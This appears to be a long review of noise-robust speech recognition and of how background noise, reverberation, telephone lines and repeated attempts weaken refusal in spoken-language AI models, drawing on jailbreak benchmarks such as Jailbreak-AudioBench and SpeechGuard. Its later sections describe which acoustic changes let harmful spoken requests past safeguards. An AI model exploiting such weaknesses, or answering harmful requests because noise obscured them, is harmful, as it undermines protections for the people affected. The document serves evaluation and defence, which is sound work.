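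Lippmann and colleagues give two reasons for the benefit. First, people raise their voices in loud noise, a reaction known as the Lombard effect, and training on similar loud speech prepared the recogniser for this. Second, the recogniser could learn from varied examples which features of a word are reliable. It stored each feature's average and a measure of how much it varied. Louder speech has relatively more energy at high frequencies, so features that reflect the balance between high and low frequencies varied more in the multi-style examples, and the recogniser gave them less weight. The varied examples also contained details that were blurred in normal speech, such as the small burst of sound that can end the "k" in "break", which only the multi-style model included.

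Multi-style training even reduced errors on ordinary speech. The two methods performed about equally on recordings from the same session as the training examples, but multi-style training did better on sessions one to three weeks later, because people's normal speech had changed in the meantime. Five examples from one session covered only a narrow range of how a person normally talks.

A recogniser could still make many errors in a condition it had been trained on. In another paper in the same proceedings, Yeunung Chen trained one recogniser on five normal examples of each word and another on 11 examples covering normal speech and five other styles, including shouting. The error rate on shouted words was 86.4% for the first recogniser and 43.6% for the second, but shouting remained by far the hardest style.

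### Aurora-2 as a worked case

Aurora-2 applied the same principle to background noise. Its clean and multi-condition training sets contain the same 8,440 utterances (Djeffal, Kheddar and colleagues, 2025, *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition*). The multi-condition set divides them into 20 groups, one for each combination of four noises with five levels: 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB, and clean. Each group has 422 utterances (*Adversarial Multi-Task Deep Learning for Noise-Robust Voice Activity Detection*) and a weight q(c) of 1/20 in the objective. Four of the groups are clean, so clean speech makes up a fifth of the training data.

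*Robust Digit Recognition in Noisy Environments* (Saon, Huerta and Jan, 2001) lists the standard recogniser's results at every noise level. The table shows them converted to word error rates for the seen and unseen noises.

| SNR of test speech | Seen noises, clean training | Seen noises, multi-condition training | Unseen noises, clean training | Unseen noises, multi-condition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
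| Clean | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 dB | 4.7% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 15 dB | 12.7% | 3.1% | 18.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 dB | 32.3% | 5.1% | 41.0% | 6.9% |
| 5 dB | 60.5% | 12.2% | 68.1% | 15.3% |
| 0 dB | 83.0% | 38.3% | 86.3% | 39.5% |
| −5 dB | 92.1% | 75.4% | 92.3% | 74.1% |

The benefit depends much more on the noise level than on whether the training data included that type of noise. At 10 dB, multi-condition training removed 84% of the errors with seen noises and 83% with unseen ones. At 0 dB, which is 5 dB below the noisiest training speech, it removed 54% in both cases. At −5 dB it removed only about a fifth.

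Some of that decline was unavoidable, because strong noise destroys information that no training can restore, but recognisers could make better use of the information that remained. Dai, Teng and colleagues (2016), in *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also tested multi-condition training on Aurora-2, with several ways of turning sound into features. One of these rescales every feature to a standard average and spread, which cancels some of the steady shift that noise or a microphone causes. At −5 dB, this reduced the error rate from 73.2% to 57.4% with the same training speech, so better features can help in addition to more varied data.

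Training on varied data still reduced errors more than better processing did. Saon and colleagues built their own recogniser for the same task and tried to improve the clean-trained version by estimating the noise and channel in each recording and correcting for them. With their best combination of corrections, its average error rates were between 23.8% and 26.2% on the three parts of the test. The same recogniser with multi-condition training and no corrections had error rates between 9.8% and 13.0%.

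The training data for Aurora-4 also combines noise with a change of microphone. According to Parihar, Picone and colleagues, in *Performance Analysis of the Aurora Large Vocabulary Baseline System*, half the training sentences come from the headset and half from a second microphone. A quarter of each half has no added noise, and the rest has one of six noises at 10 to 20 dB. Each combination of a noise and a type of microphone therefore has about 446 sentences. The neural recognisers described earlier were trained on mixtures of this kind, yet noise and a second microphone together still badly reduced their accuracy. Training on a combination of problems evidently does not make it harmless.

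### Simulated rooms and bigger mixtures

To add reverberation, a developer needs many room impulse responses, and measuring them means taking equipment to many rooms. A common alternative is to calculate them by treating each reflection as sound from a mirror image of the talker behind the wall. If the direct path to the microphone is 2 metres and the path from the image is 5 metres, the reflection arrives about 9 milliseconds late. It has 40% of the direct sound's amplitude, or less if the wall absorbs some of it. Adding up the sound from thousands of such images, including images of images, gives the impulse response of an empty, box-shaped room.

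In *A study on data augmentation of reverberant speech for robust speech recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) compared recognisers trained on speech with simulated room impulse responses to recognisers trained on speech with measured ones. They tested them on several large-vocabulary tasks. The measured responses gave better results at first, but the difference disappeared when the training data also included point-source noises, which come from one spot in the room, as a radio's sound does. Recognisers trained this way also improved on speech recorded close to the microphone.

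Google used simulated rooms on a much larger scale for its Google Home speaker, as Kim, Misra and colleagues (2017) describe in *Generation of Large-Scale Simulated Utterances in Virtual Rooms to Train Deep-Neural Networks for Far-Field Speech Recognition in Google Home*. Their simulator covered millions of room sizes and varied the reverberation time, the SNR and the positions of the talker, noises and microphones. It drew a new configuration each time a training example was used, so the recogniser was almost never trained on the same audio twice. In Aurora-2, by contrast, each utterance had a single noise at a single level, which a model could in principle memorise. Kim and colleagues report large improvements on both simulated test speech and speech rerecorded in real conditions.

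A year later, in *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018) tried to replace Google's separate recognisers for different products with one. Each existing recogniser specialised in a domain, defined by its application, sampling rate and codec, and did much worse outside it. The researchers trained the new model on 162,000 hours of speech from several domains, and distorted each utterance during training to imitate background noise, codecs and different sampling rates.

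The single model worked almost as well as versions fine-tuned for particular domains, and it generalised better to new conditions. It was also a better starting point for further training. After adapting to 10 hours of speech from a new domain, it matched a recogniser trained from scratch on 70 times as much speech from that domain. For a developer whose users are in an unusual setting, this suggests training broadly first, then collecting a little real speech from that setting.

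### Distortions that imitate no real place

Augmentation does not have to sound realistic. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) works on the spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. It blanks out a random band of frequencies and a random interval of time, and sometimes stretches or squeezes the picture slightly along the time axis. The transcript stays the same. The recogniser has to use what is left, so it cannot depend on any one frequency band or moment. The method needs no noise recordings or rooms, and it takes almost no computation.

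On the harder part of LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings, Park and colleagues reached a word error rate of 6.8%, or 5.8% with a separate language model, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system of the traditional design. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the masks, because the kind of recogniser also differed. Park and colleagues also found that their networks, which had previously memorised the training data, had difficulty fitting it with masking, so larger networks and longer training began to improve accuracy. Most of the gain came from the blanked-out blocks and little from the stretching.

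Oglic and colleagues trained recognisers on clean Aurora-4 speech altered only with computer-generated white noise (a steady hiss) and with filters that kept or removed bands of frequencies. On a test containing babble, cars, trains and other real noises, these recognisers were competitive with one trained on the same types of noise as the test. Realistic training noise therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, at least when the distortions force a recogniser to rely on many cues.

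### How web data took over part of the work

A large enough collection of real recordings already covers many rooms, microphones and codecs. Radford and colleagues trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet without augmentation, relying on the variety of the recordings for the robustness described earlier. Web recordings also include people who adjusted their voices because they were talking in noisy places, an effect that adding noise to a recording cannot reproduce.

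Web data did not make augmentation redundant, however. Radford and colleagues added SpecAugment when they trained a later version of Whisper for longer. In a simulation the developer sets the weights q(c), but in web data they depend on what people uploaded with a transcript. Recordings of someone speaking to a device from across a kitchen are probably rare in web data, since people seldom publish and transcribe those requests.

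### The cost on clean speech

In the Aurora-2 results, multi-condition training raised the error rate on clean speech from 1.0% to 1.5%, which is 50% more errors. Dai and colleagues tested seven kinds of features and found that it increased clean-speech errors with every one, by between about 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points.

Multi-condition training probably makes these recognisers less accurate on clean speech because their capacity is limited. They describe each piece of a word with a small set of statistical distributions, and after this training the same set has to cover both clean and noisy versions. The distributions become broader and distinguish similar clean sounds less sharply. The recognisers also train on less clean speech, since only a fifth of the multi-condition data is clean.

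If that explanation is right, a more flexible recogniser should lose less accuracy on clean speech, and some results fit this. In the recogniser that Saon and colleagues built, multi-condition training raised the error rate on clean speech from 0.6% to 0.9%. When the recogniser also adapted to each speaker, the multi-condition version had an error rate of 0.5%, against 0.6% for the clean-trained one. In neural recognisers, more varied training data can even improve accuracy on clean speech. When Mitra and Franco added simulated reverberant speech to the noisy Aurora-4 training data, the error rate on clean Aurora-4 speech fell from 2.9% to 2.6%. It also fell on the other three Aurora-4 subsets, none of which contains reverberation. The added data brought new speakers and sentences as well as new rooms, so some of the gain may have come simply from having more speech.

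Developers therefore have to check whether the change has made the recogniser worse on clean speech. Testing it on clean speech before and after the change is enough, provided they keep the results for clean and noisy speech separate.

### Conditions far from the training data

Failure in unfamiliar conditions is a more serious problem. Oglic and colleagues note that multi-condition training helps a great deal when the test conditions resemble the training conditions, but that error rates rise sharply in new environments. Developers cannot anticipate every noise, level, room and microphone that users will encounter.

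Robustness depends on how many kinds of distortion the training covers, and a long list of noises can still cover only one kind. The clearest example is Mitra and Franco's recogniser, which made more than twice as many errors in a real reverberant room when its training had included noise but no reverberation.

Mitra and Franco then tried to close the gap without any transcripts of reverberant speech. They ran the recogniser on REVERB's reverberant training recordings and trained it further on its own output, treating that output as correct transcripts. One round of this reduced the error rate in the real room from 46.9% to 37.4%. Many of the automatic transcripts were wrong, so they also tried keeping only the recordings for which a measure of disorder in the network's activity suggested that the transcripts were more reliable. This reduced the error rate slightly further, to between 36.1%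 and 36.6%. Training on the same kind of speech with correct transcripts gave a much lower error rate, 21.2%, and simulation provides such transcripts without extra transcription work. The extra training on automatic transcripts also raised the error rate on clean Aurora-4 speech from 2.9% to between 3.1% and 3.3%.

Another approach changes the training objective. *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition* (2016) describes a recogniser with a second, smaller classifier attached to one of its inner layers. The classifier learns to distinguish clean speech from noisy speech, while training pushes the recogniser to make that impossible. If the inner layer carries no information about the noise, the later layers cannot depend on it. The experiment started with clean speech, added the six Aurora-4 noises to the training data one at a time, and tested on the unseen noises. The recogniser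 with the extra classifier generalised better to those noises than one given plain multi-condition training. But all six noises were of the same general kind, so the result does not show that the method would cope with a change as large as reverberation.

### Simulated rooms and real talkers

Simulated speech differs from real speech even when the training data covers the right kind of distortion. A simulated room is simpler than a real one, since it usually has no furniture and the talker stays still.

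Ko and colleagues found that adding point-source noise made up for the difference between simulated and measured room responses, but this closes the gap only for the room's acoustics. In both versions of their training data, the speakers had not been in the simulated room and could not hear the noise. Vincent and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the gap between simulated and real speech in the final CHiME-3 test.

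Multi-style training captures changes in people's voices that simulation misses, because adding noise to a recording does not change how the person spoke. These changes can have a large effect. In Chen's results, a recogniser trained on normal speech got 1.0% of words wrong when people spoke normally, 19.6% when they spoke as they do in noise, and 29.1% when they spoke loudly. A developer can combine the two methods by recording people who speak loudly, softly and fast, and then adding room acoustics and noise to those recordings. Acted loud speech differs slightly from the speech of someone struggling to be heard, but in the Lincoln Laboratory tests it was close enough to be useful for training. Speech by people who heard noise through earphones was one of the two conditions that improved most, although the training data included no such speech.

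## What noise, reverberation and channel change do to refusal rates

An early sign that acoustic conditions affect refusal came from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 speech language model that ChatGPT Voice no longer uses. For its system card, OpenAI converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech, played them to the model, and scored transcripts of its spoken answers. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the written tests and 93% of the spoken ones. It avoided over-refusal in 81% of the written tests and 82% of the spoken ones. Refusal learned from text carried over to clean speech with little loss, although the share of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%.

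OpenAI reports "anecdotal evidence" from testers that the model's safety weakened when the incoming audio was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes. Intentional or accidental interruptions while the model was talking had a similar effect. OpenAI lists these among the problems for which its remedies were new or unfinished. The anecdotes show that failures happened, but not how often, or whether the model would have refused the same requests in a quiet room.

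The safety tests could not have detected the problem because the test speech contained no noise. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may miss the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of actual use. It tested 27 recorded English voices from many countries and three of its own system voices, and found no difference in refusal between them. But this varied only the speaker and did not reproduce the rooms and microphones of actual use.

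Newer documentation has not filled this gap. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-Live gives no safety scores by acoustic condition. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a report on an open model that can listen and speak at the same time, gives a refusal rate of 100% on 520 harmful requests. The model's training had included spoken safety examples, and the test requests were direct and used synthetic speech from Google. A perfect score on clean speech is weak evidence about noisy speech, as Saini and colleagues' tests of recognisers showed.

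### From text to clean speech

Measuring the effect of noise on refusal requires comparing a noisy spoken request with a clean spoken version of it. If the noisy request is compared only with a written version, a model's failure to refuse in speech what it refuses in text could be mistaken for an effect of noise.

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as clean synthetic speech, and used another model to grade the answers. The average harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests answered with harmful content, was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech.

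Almost all of that increase came from one model. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of the written requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones, which alone raises the 12-model average by 4.1 points. Compliance among the other 11 models rose by about half a point on average, with some complying more in speech and others more in text. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, went from 6.9% to 7.3%. Refusal mostly carried over to clean speech in these models, but a developer who relied on the average would have missed LLaMA-Omni's increase.

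The 12 models are now old. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, in English and Chinese. Again, the models refused plainly harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate even rose, from 82.5% on English text to 92.1% on clean speech.

Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when asked to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and software passwords. Wang and colleagues found that it refused 75.9% of these requests in writing but only 21.1% in clean speech. Its refusal of harmful requests had carried over from writing to speech, so a good result for one kind of refusal does not guarantee a good result for another. Any test in noise would need a separate clean-speech baseline for each kind.

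### Adding background noise

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest published comparison of refusal with and without noise. Most of the study concerns deliberate attacks, but part of it adds a single background noise to spoken requests. The researchers converted 2,497 openly harmful requests to synthetic speech and made copies with crowd noise, machinery noise or white noise. They gave each version once to eight open models. An answer counted as compliance only if Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier, classified it as harmful and it was more than 50 words long. For GPT-4o-Audio, which charges for use, they used a sample of 262 requests.

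The table shows each model's harmful-compliance rate without added noise and the change, in percentage points, with each noise.

| Model | No added noise | Crowd | Machinery | White noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
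| BLSP | 47.5% | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 |

Noise had no consistent effect across models. Crowd noise raised SALMONN-13B's compliance rate from less than a third of the requests to well over half, but lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 16.8% to 9.1%. The average change across the nine models was an increase of about 4 percentage points, but hardly any model changed by close to that amount. Two versions of SALMONN with nearly identical compliance rates in clean speech differed by more than 11 points in crowd noise.

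Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. With about 2,500 requests and one answer to each, random variation could produce differences of two or three points. The changes for BLSP and R1-AQA are all within that range, but the increases for SALMONN and the decreases for Qwen2-Audio are well outside it.

The test is large enough to rule out a jump like SALMONN's for GPT-4o-Audio, but too small to show whether crowd noise doubled the model's rate of harmful answers or left it unchanged. Its rate of 0.7% on the original recordings is two of the 262 requests, and the increase with crowd noise is two more. The choice of judge could change the count by more than that. Three volunteers who read the model's answers to the original recordings counted three, five and six harmful ones, where Llama Guard 3 had counted two.

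The size of the increase also depended on the kind of noise. Machinery noise raised SALMONN-7B's rate nearly three times as much as white noise did. Crowd noise more than doubled VITA-1.5's rate, perhaps because a crowd consists of voices, while machinery and white noise hardly changed it. A developer who tested VITA-1.5 only with white noise, the easiest kind to generate, would have missed this effect.

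Cheng and colleagues also tested 2,203 requests whose harm is less obvious. The eight open models complied with fewer of these, according to Llama Guard 3, and noise changed their compliance in a similar pattern but by smaller amounts. With crowd noise, the compliance rate rose by 7.7 points for SALMONN-13B and 5.6 for SALMONN-7B, and fell by 2.0 for Qwen2-Audio.

Harmful compliance can fall without a rise in refusals if a model mishears requests and gives harmless, irrelevant answers, or if it answers more briefly in noise, because short answers don't count as compliance. The results for Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT could therefore reflect more refusals, more misunderstandings or shorter answers.

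It is also unclear how loud the noise was. Cheng and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as −30 dB. Taken literally, this means the noise had a thousand times the power of the speech, and the models could hardly have followed the requests. They may have meant that the noise was 30 dB below the speech. SALMONN's large increases would then be more worrying, since noise that faint would leave almost every word audible. Either way, the study used only one noise level, so it can't show how refusal changes as noise increases, which the Aurora-2 results did show for word errors.

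SALMONN-13B also complied more often after most of the other changes the researchers made to the speech, including changes in loudness and pitch, so its problem does not seem to be specific to noise. Its refusal may already have been fragile, so that almost any change to the original recording weakened it.

### What happens to noisy speech inside the models

To find out why the models differed, Cheng and colleagues examined how three of them represent altered speech by recording the vectors for each request at the audio encoder and at several layers of the language model. They then plotted the vectors using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. If the points group by type of noise or edit, the model mainly represents how a request sounds, whereas grouping by topic means it mainly represents what the request means.

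At the audio encoder, all three models grouped recordings mainly by how they had been altered. The differences appeared later:

- In Qwen2-Audio, the points had regrouped by meaning by layer 8. By layer 31, the altered recordings lay almost on top of the originals.
- In MiniCPM-o-2.6, the regrouping began earlier but was still incomplete at layer 27.
- In SALMONN-7B, the altered recordings remained in separate groups all the way to layer 31.

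The models' vulnerability to noise follows the same order. Qwen2-Audio never complied more in noise, MiniCPM-o-2.6 changed a little, and SALMONN-7B complied much more. The pattern also fits Lu and colleagues' account of how refusal spreads between similar prompts. If a model represents the noisy and clean versions of a request similarly, a refusal learned for one should apply to the other.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. It rests on three models, which also differ in their training data, text models and original safety training. A t-SNE map can exaggerate or hide distances, although Cheng and colleagues got the same picture with a second mapping method. Nobody tested whether changing the representations changes refusal. If Qwen2-Audio treated noisy and clean requests as the same, its compliance rate should have stayed the same, but crowd noise cut it by almost half.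 Some information about the noise must have survived, or the noise must have changed which words the model recognized.

Peng and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared text with clean speech. In the last layer of LLaMA-Omni, the model whose compliance rose from 9.6% to 58.9%, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when written but a single group when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, which complied about equally in text and speech, harmful and harmless spoken requests stayed separate. Merging is therefore useful only when it brings together versions of the same request, because a model that also merges harmful requests with harmless ones has lost the distinction that refusal depends on.

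### Faint noise and repeated attempts

*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of random noise as a baseline for a study of attacks. Its test improves on the previous ones by using recorded human speech for the harmful requests. Fifteen American English speakers read 180 questions, recorded at two sampling rates for a total of 360 recordings. Four of the five models tested came from Amazon's laboratory and had learned refusal from synthetic speech. The fifth was SpeechGPT, a public model from 2023.

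The researchers tested each model only on recordings it had originally answered safely. They added white noise at an SNR of 30 dB or 60 dB and tried each recording three times. They counted a refusal as broken if any of the three answers was both unsafe and relevant to the question. The relevance requirement excludes cases where the model misheard the question and produced unsafe nonsense.

| Model | Refusals broken at 30 dB | Refusals broken at 60 dB |
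| --- | --- | --- |
| S-FlanT5, without speech recognition training | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| S-FlanT5 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| S-Mistral | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.3% | 22.2% |

Models lost up to a fifth of their refusals with very faint noise in the audio, but probably not because the noise interfered with the speech. At 60 dB, the noise has a millionth of the power of the speech, so a listener would be unlikely to notice it. If it were interfering, making it a thousand times more powerful, at 30 dB, should have done more harm, but this had almost no further effect, and for SpeechGPT the rate of lost refusals fell slightly.

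Repeated attempts alone may explain the result. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten, whatever the noise, will do so at least once in three attempts 27% of the time. Selecting recordings that initially got safe answers adds to the effect, because their results can only stay safe or become unsafe. The right comparison would be three more attempts with the unchanged recordings. If these led to as many harmful answers as the noisy attempts did, the noise would have had no effect of its own. The results are better evidence that SpeechGPT's refusals were unstable than that noise caused the harmful answers.

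This instability still matters in use, because someone who repeats a request always gives the model a slightly different recording. If the model's refusal depends on such tiny differences, asking three times will fairly often get past it.

The same noise had a clearer effect on ordinary helpfulness. Peri and colleagues gave three of the Amazon models 100 harmless questions. At 30 dB, the number answered helpfully fell from 81 to 69 for S-Mistral-FT, from 79 to 71 for S-Mistral and from 42 to 30 for S-FlanT5. These falls of 8 to 12 points are larger than any of the three models' rates of broken refusals at that level. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the models evidently lost helpfulness in noise at least as readily as safety. The scores do not separate refused questions from misunderstood ones, so they do not show whether noise caused over-refusal.

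### Everyday variation in newer models

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary conditions in recent models. They used text, clean speech and varied speech, in which talkers differed in accent, age, gender and emotion. They also added classical music or noise from public places to 30% of the varied recordings, at 40% of the amplitude of the speech, or an SNR of about 8 dB. Saini and colleagues found many recognition errors at that level, though their recordings also contained reverberation.

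For the requests about private information, clean and varied speech can be compared directly. In one set, the models had to avoid spreading sensitive details about someone's health, relationships or work. Refusal rates were lower with varied speech than with clean speech in seven of the eight model versions, usually by less than four percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell the most, from 61.7% to 53.0%, and it disclosed the information in 45.0% of cases, up from 37.3%. On requests involving account numbers and other credentials, the changes were smaller and more mixed, with five versions refusing less often and three slightly more often.

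It is unclear how much of Gemini 3 Pro's 8.7-point fall in refusal rate came from noise. Recordings with noise or music made up only 30% of the total, so if they accounted for the entire fall, refusal on them must have dropped by about 29 points. If accents or emotion accounted for it, noise might have had no effect. A separate score for the noisy recordings would show whether noise had a large effect or a negligible one.

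The test also excludes much of the speech that would be hardest to understand. Wang and colleagues transcribed each synthetic recording with Whisper and discarded it if more than 5% of the words were wrong. This suited their aim of testing whether models respond appropriately to speech they can understand, but a person in a noisy kitchen may well be harder to understand than the recordings they kept. The filter also removed some accents more often than others, including 9.2% of recordings in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, so the speakers whom recognisers transcribe least accurately are slightly underrepresented.

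Two other tests also do not isolate the effect of ordinary conditions. VoiceBench, a widely used test of voice assistants, includes variations in speakers and surroundings, but its harmful requests are the same 520 in Google's synthetic speech that *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* used. AudioTrust, a broader test of safety, fairness and privacy, uses real recordings, but Wang and colleagues point out that its items on background sound change the words as well as the sound, so a difference in score could come from either.

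### Reverberation and telephone lines

There is even less evidence on reverberation, but it points more consistently in one direction. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) found that adding simulated reverberation to synthetic speech greatly increased harmful compliance in all five open models they tested. This fits OpenAI's anecdotes about echoes in GPT-4o and Mitra and Franco's finding that training a recogniser on many noises did not prepare it for reverberation. Roh et al. used artificial rooms and voices, so it is unknown whether refusal weakens as much in real living rooms.

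The effect of a telephone line on refusal is even less clear. Peri and colleagues collected each harmful question at 8,000 samples a second, the rate of a traditional telephone line, and at 16,000, but they combined the two sets in their results. Separate scores would have shown whether losing the higher frequencies affects refusal, though not how the codec and lost packets of a real call affect it.

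*τ-Voice* (2026) compares voice agents from three providers on customer-service tasks in clean and realistic conditions, but it measures task completion rather than refusal. The realistic calls include indoor or outdoor noise, sudden sounds about once a minute, muffling, interruptions, a range of accents, and the loss of about 2% of audio frames. Further tests add noise, accents and interruptions separately to find which does the most harm. Both the clean and the realistic calls use a telephone codec, so a version with harmful requests would also need calls without the codec to isolate the effect of the telephone line.

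*TELEVAL* covers 11 conditions, including reverberation, other talkers, a distant speaker, missing packets and the loss of high frequencies, but it scores the quality of answers rather than refusal. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) adds crowded café or forest sounds to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *AOR-Bench* measures refusal, but its background sounds are clues to the meaning of a request rather than noise. The recordings and software for testing refusal in ordinary conditions therefore largely exist, and the main things missing are the harmful requests and the scoring.

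### Real voices and newer models

Most of these results come from synthetic speech, but real voices seem to make little difference in quiet conditions. Peng and colleagues had six people record harmful requests and found an average compliance rate of 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for synthetic speech. The second figure is higher than the 21.5% given earlier for synthetic speech because the researchers list two different results for one model, GLM-4-Voice. Wang and colleagues had three people record part of their test, in which the right answer depends on cues such as an angry voice or a child in the background. The average scores changed by about three points or less, in no consistent direction.

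These comparisons support using synthetic speech for clean baselines, but not for noisy conditions. The speakers were reading scripts, and nothing suggests that they had to speak over background noise. In the final CHiME-3 test, recognisers did worse on real speech than on simulated speech mainly because of how people spoke in noisy places. This change in speech could also affect refusal.

The age of the models also limits these results. All the models in the Amazon study, and most of those that Cheng and colleagues tested, date from 2023 or 2024, and several started from text models with weak safety training. Newer models may refuse more consistently, as GPT-4o-Audio did in crowd noise, but they still seem to need separate tests of speech. Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models in any of these tests, refused spoken requests for secrets far less often than written ones, and its refusal rate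 fell the most when the speech became more varied.

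## Where refusal can fail between the microphone and the answer

A model that refuses a request in a quiet room may answer it in a noisy one for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. For example, someone in a busy café might ask an assistant, "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?"

In a cascade, noise can affect the decision to help only by changing the words of the transcript. Noise can also make a speech language model miss or add words, and it can change the vectors that reach the language model even when every word is still recognisable. The vectors for the noise stay in the input while the model produces its answer.

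### Lost words

If noise hides the word "neighbour's" in "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?", the assistant receives what looks like a reasonable question from someone locked out of their own house. A helpful answer would also work on the neighbour's house. If noise hides the whole sentence, the assistant will probably ask the person to repeat it or say something irrelevant, which does no harm.

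Moderate noise may therefore be more dangerous than very loud noise. As a rough model, suppose each word survives with probability s, independently of the others. The request will seem harmless if noise hides "neighbour's" but spares "get", "house", "without" and "key". The chance of this is

(1 − s) × s⁴,

which is 4% when s is 0.95, 8% when s is 0.8, and 3% when s is 0.5. Real noise tends to hide adjacent words together, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the same rise and fall should appear in a real test.

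*TELEVAL* shows how noise affects a model's understanding of whole questions. Its noise test measures the share of 300 general-knowledge questions in synthetic Chinese speech that each model answers correctly. Qwen3-Omni answered 71.0% correctly in clean speech. The table shows its scores at several signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs).

| SNR | Babble | White noise | Several background talkers | Everyday noise | Everyday noise and reverberation |
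| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 dB | 69.0% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 10 dB | 65.0% | 67.0% | 64.7% | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| 5 dB | 65.3% | 67.0% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| 0 dB | 61.3% | 58.7% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| −5 dB | 34.7% | 46.3% | 18.3% | 56.0% | 38.0% |

With babble, the score falls by about 10 points between clean speech and 0 dB, then by another 27 points between 0 and −5 dB. At 0 dB, background talkers whose words are intelligible lower the score much more than babble does, probably because their words compete with the question. As in Aurora-4, combined problems are worse than the separate results suggest. Reverberation alone never lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by more than 3.7 points, and everyday noise at 0 dB lowered it by 9.3, but the two together lowered it by 20.3.

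These scores may understate how much noise can impair refusal. A knowledge question often contains several clues to its answer, while only one word in the café request reveals the harm. Billa found a similar difference between two other tasks. When Ultravox and its matching cascade both put a news story under the wrong topic, the transcript was correct 81% of the time. When both misjudged whether a sentence was positive or negative, the transcript contained errors 66% of the time, since losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning. Refusal resembles this sentiment task whenever the harm depends on one word.

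Billa found that speech language models build something like a transcript internally and depend on it, so they can lose words in noise just as a cascade can. In Billa's direct comparison, babble did more harm to the speech language models than to the cascade. At 0 dB, they lost up to 12.7 percentage points on tasks that depend only on the words, while a cascade with Whisper lost at most 4.2. *TELEVAL* suggests that noise strongly affects a cascade's transcript but makes only small changes to the vectors in a speech language model, though the benchmark tested no cascades.

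A better encoder or recogniser would fix this failure by recovering the missing word. More refusal training on text would not help, because the model already refuses the real request and has no reason to refuse the one it received. The effect of refusal training on noisy speech is harder to predict. The model could learn to use traces of "neighbour's" if any remain in the recording, but otherwise it can only learn to refuse people who are locked out of their own homes.

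### Invented words

Recognisers can also write words that nobody spoke. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech. It produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 clips of music and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Many of these outputs are stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli attributes this to the part of Whisper that writes the transcript, which is itself a language model and falls back on fluent text when the sound contains little information.

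Word error rate is undefined for recordings without speech, because it divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts how often the recogniser writes anything. The result depends heavily on the test recordings. The paper cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 on one collection, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% on another in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*.

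Newer recognisers also output words that nobody spoke. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several on files containing only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and a fine-tuned version of the speech language model Qwen2-Audio did so for 35.5%.

Invented words seem more likely to cause over-refusal than harmful compliance, though these studies did not measure refusal. Zolkepli cites Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused for longer. An assistant could refuse a harmless request because the recogniser had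 added a violent sentence to it.

The risk appears small for a request with only a little noise before and after it. When Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone to each end of short spoken phrases, Whisper large-v3 recovered 68.5% of them, down from 69.8%. If invented words cause wrong refusals, those refusals should be concentrated in recordings with long pauses, and removing the pauses should prevent many of them.

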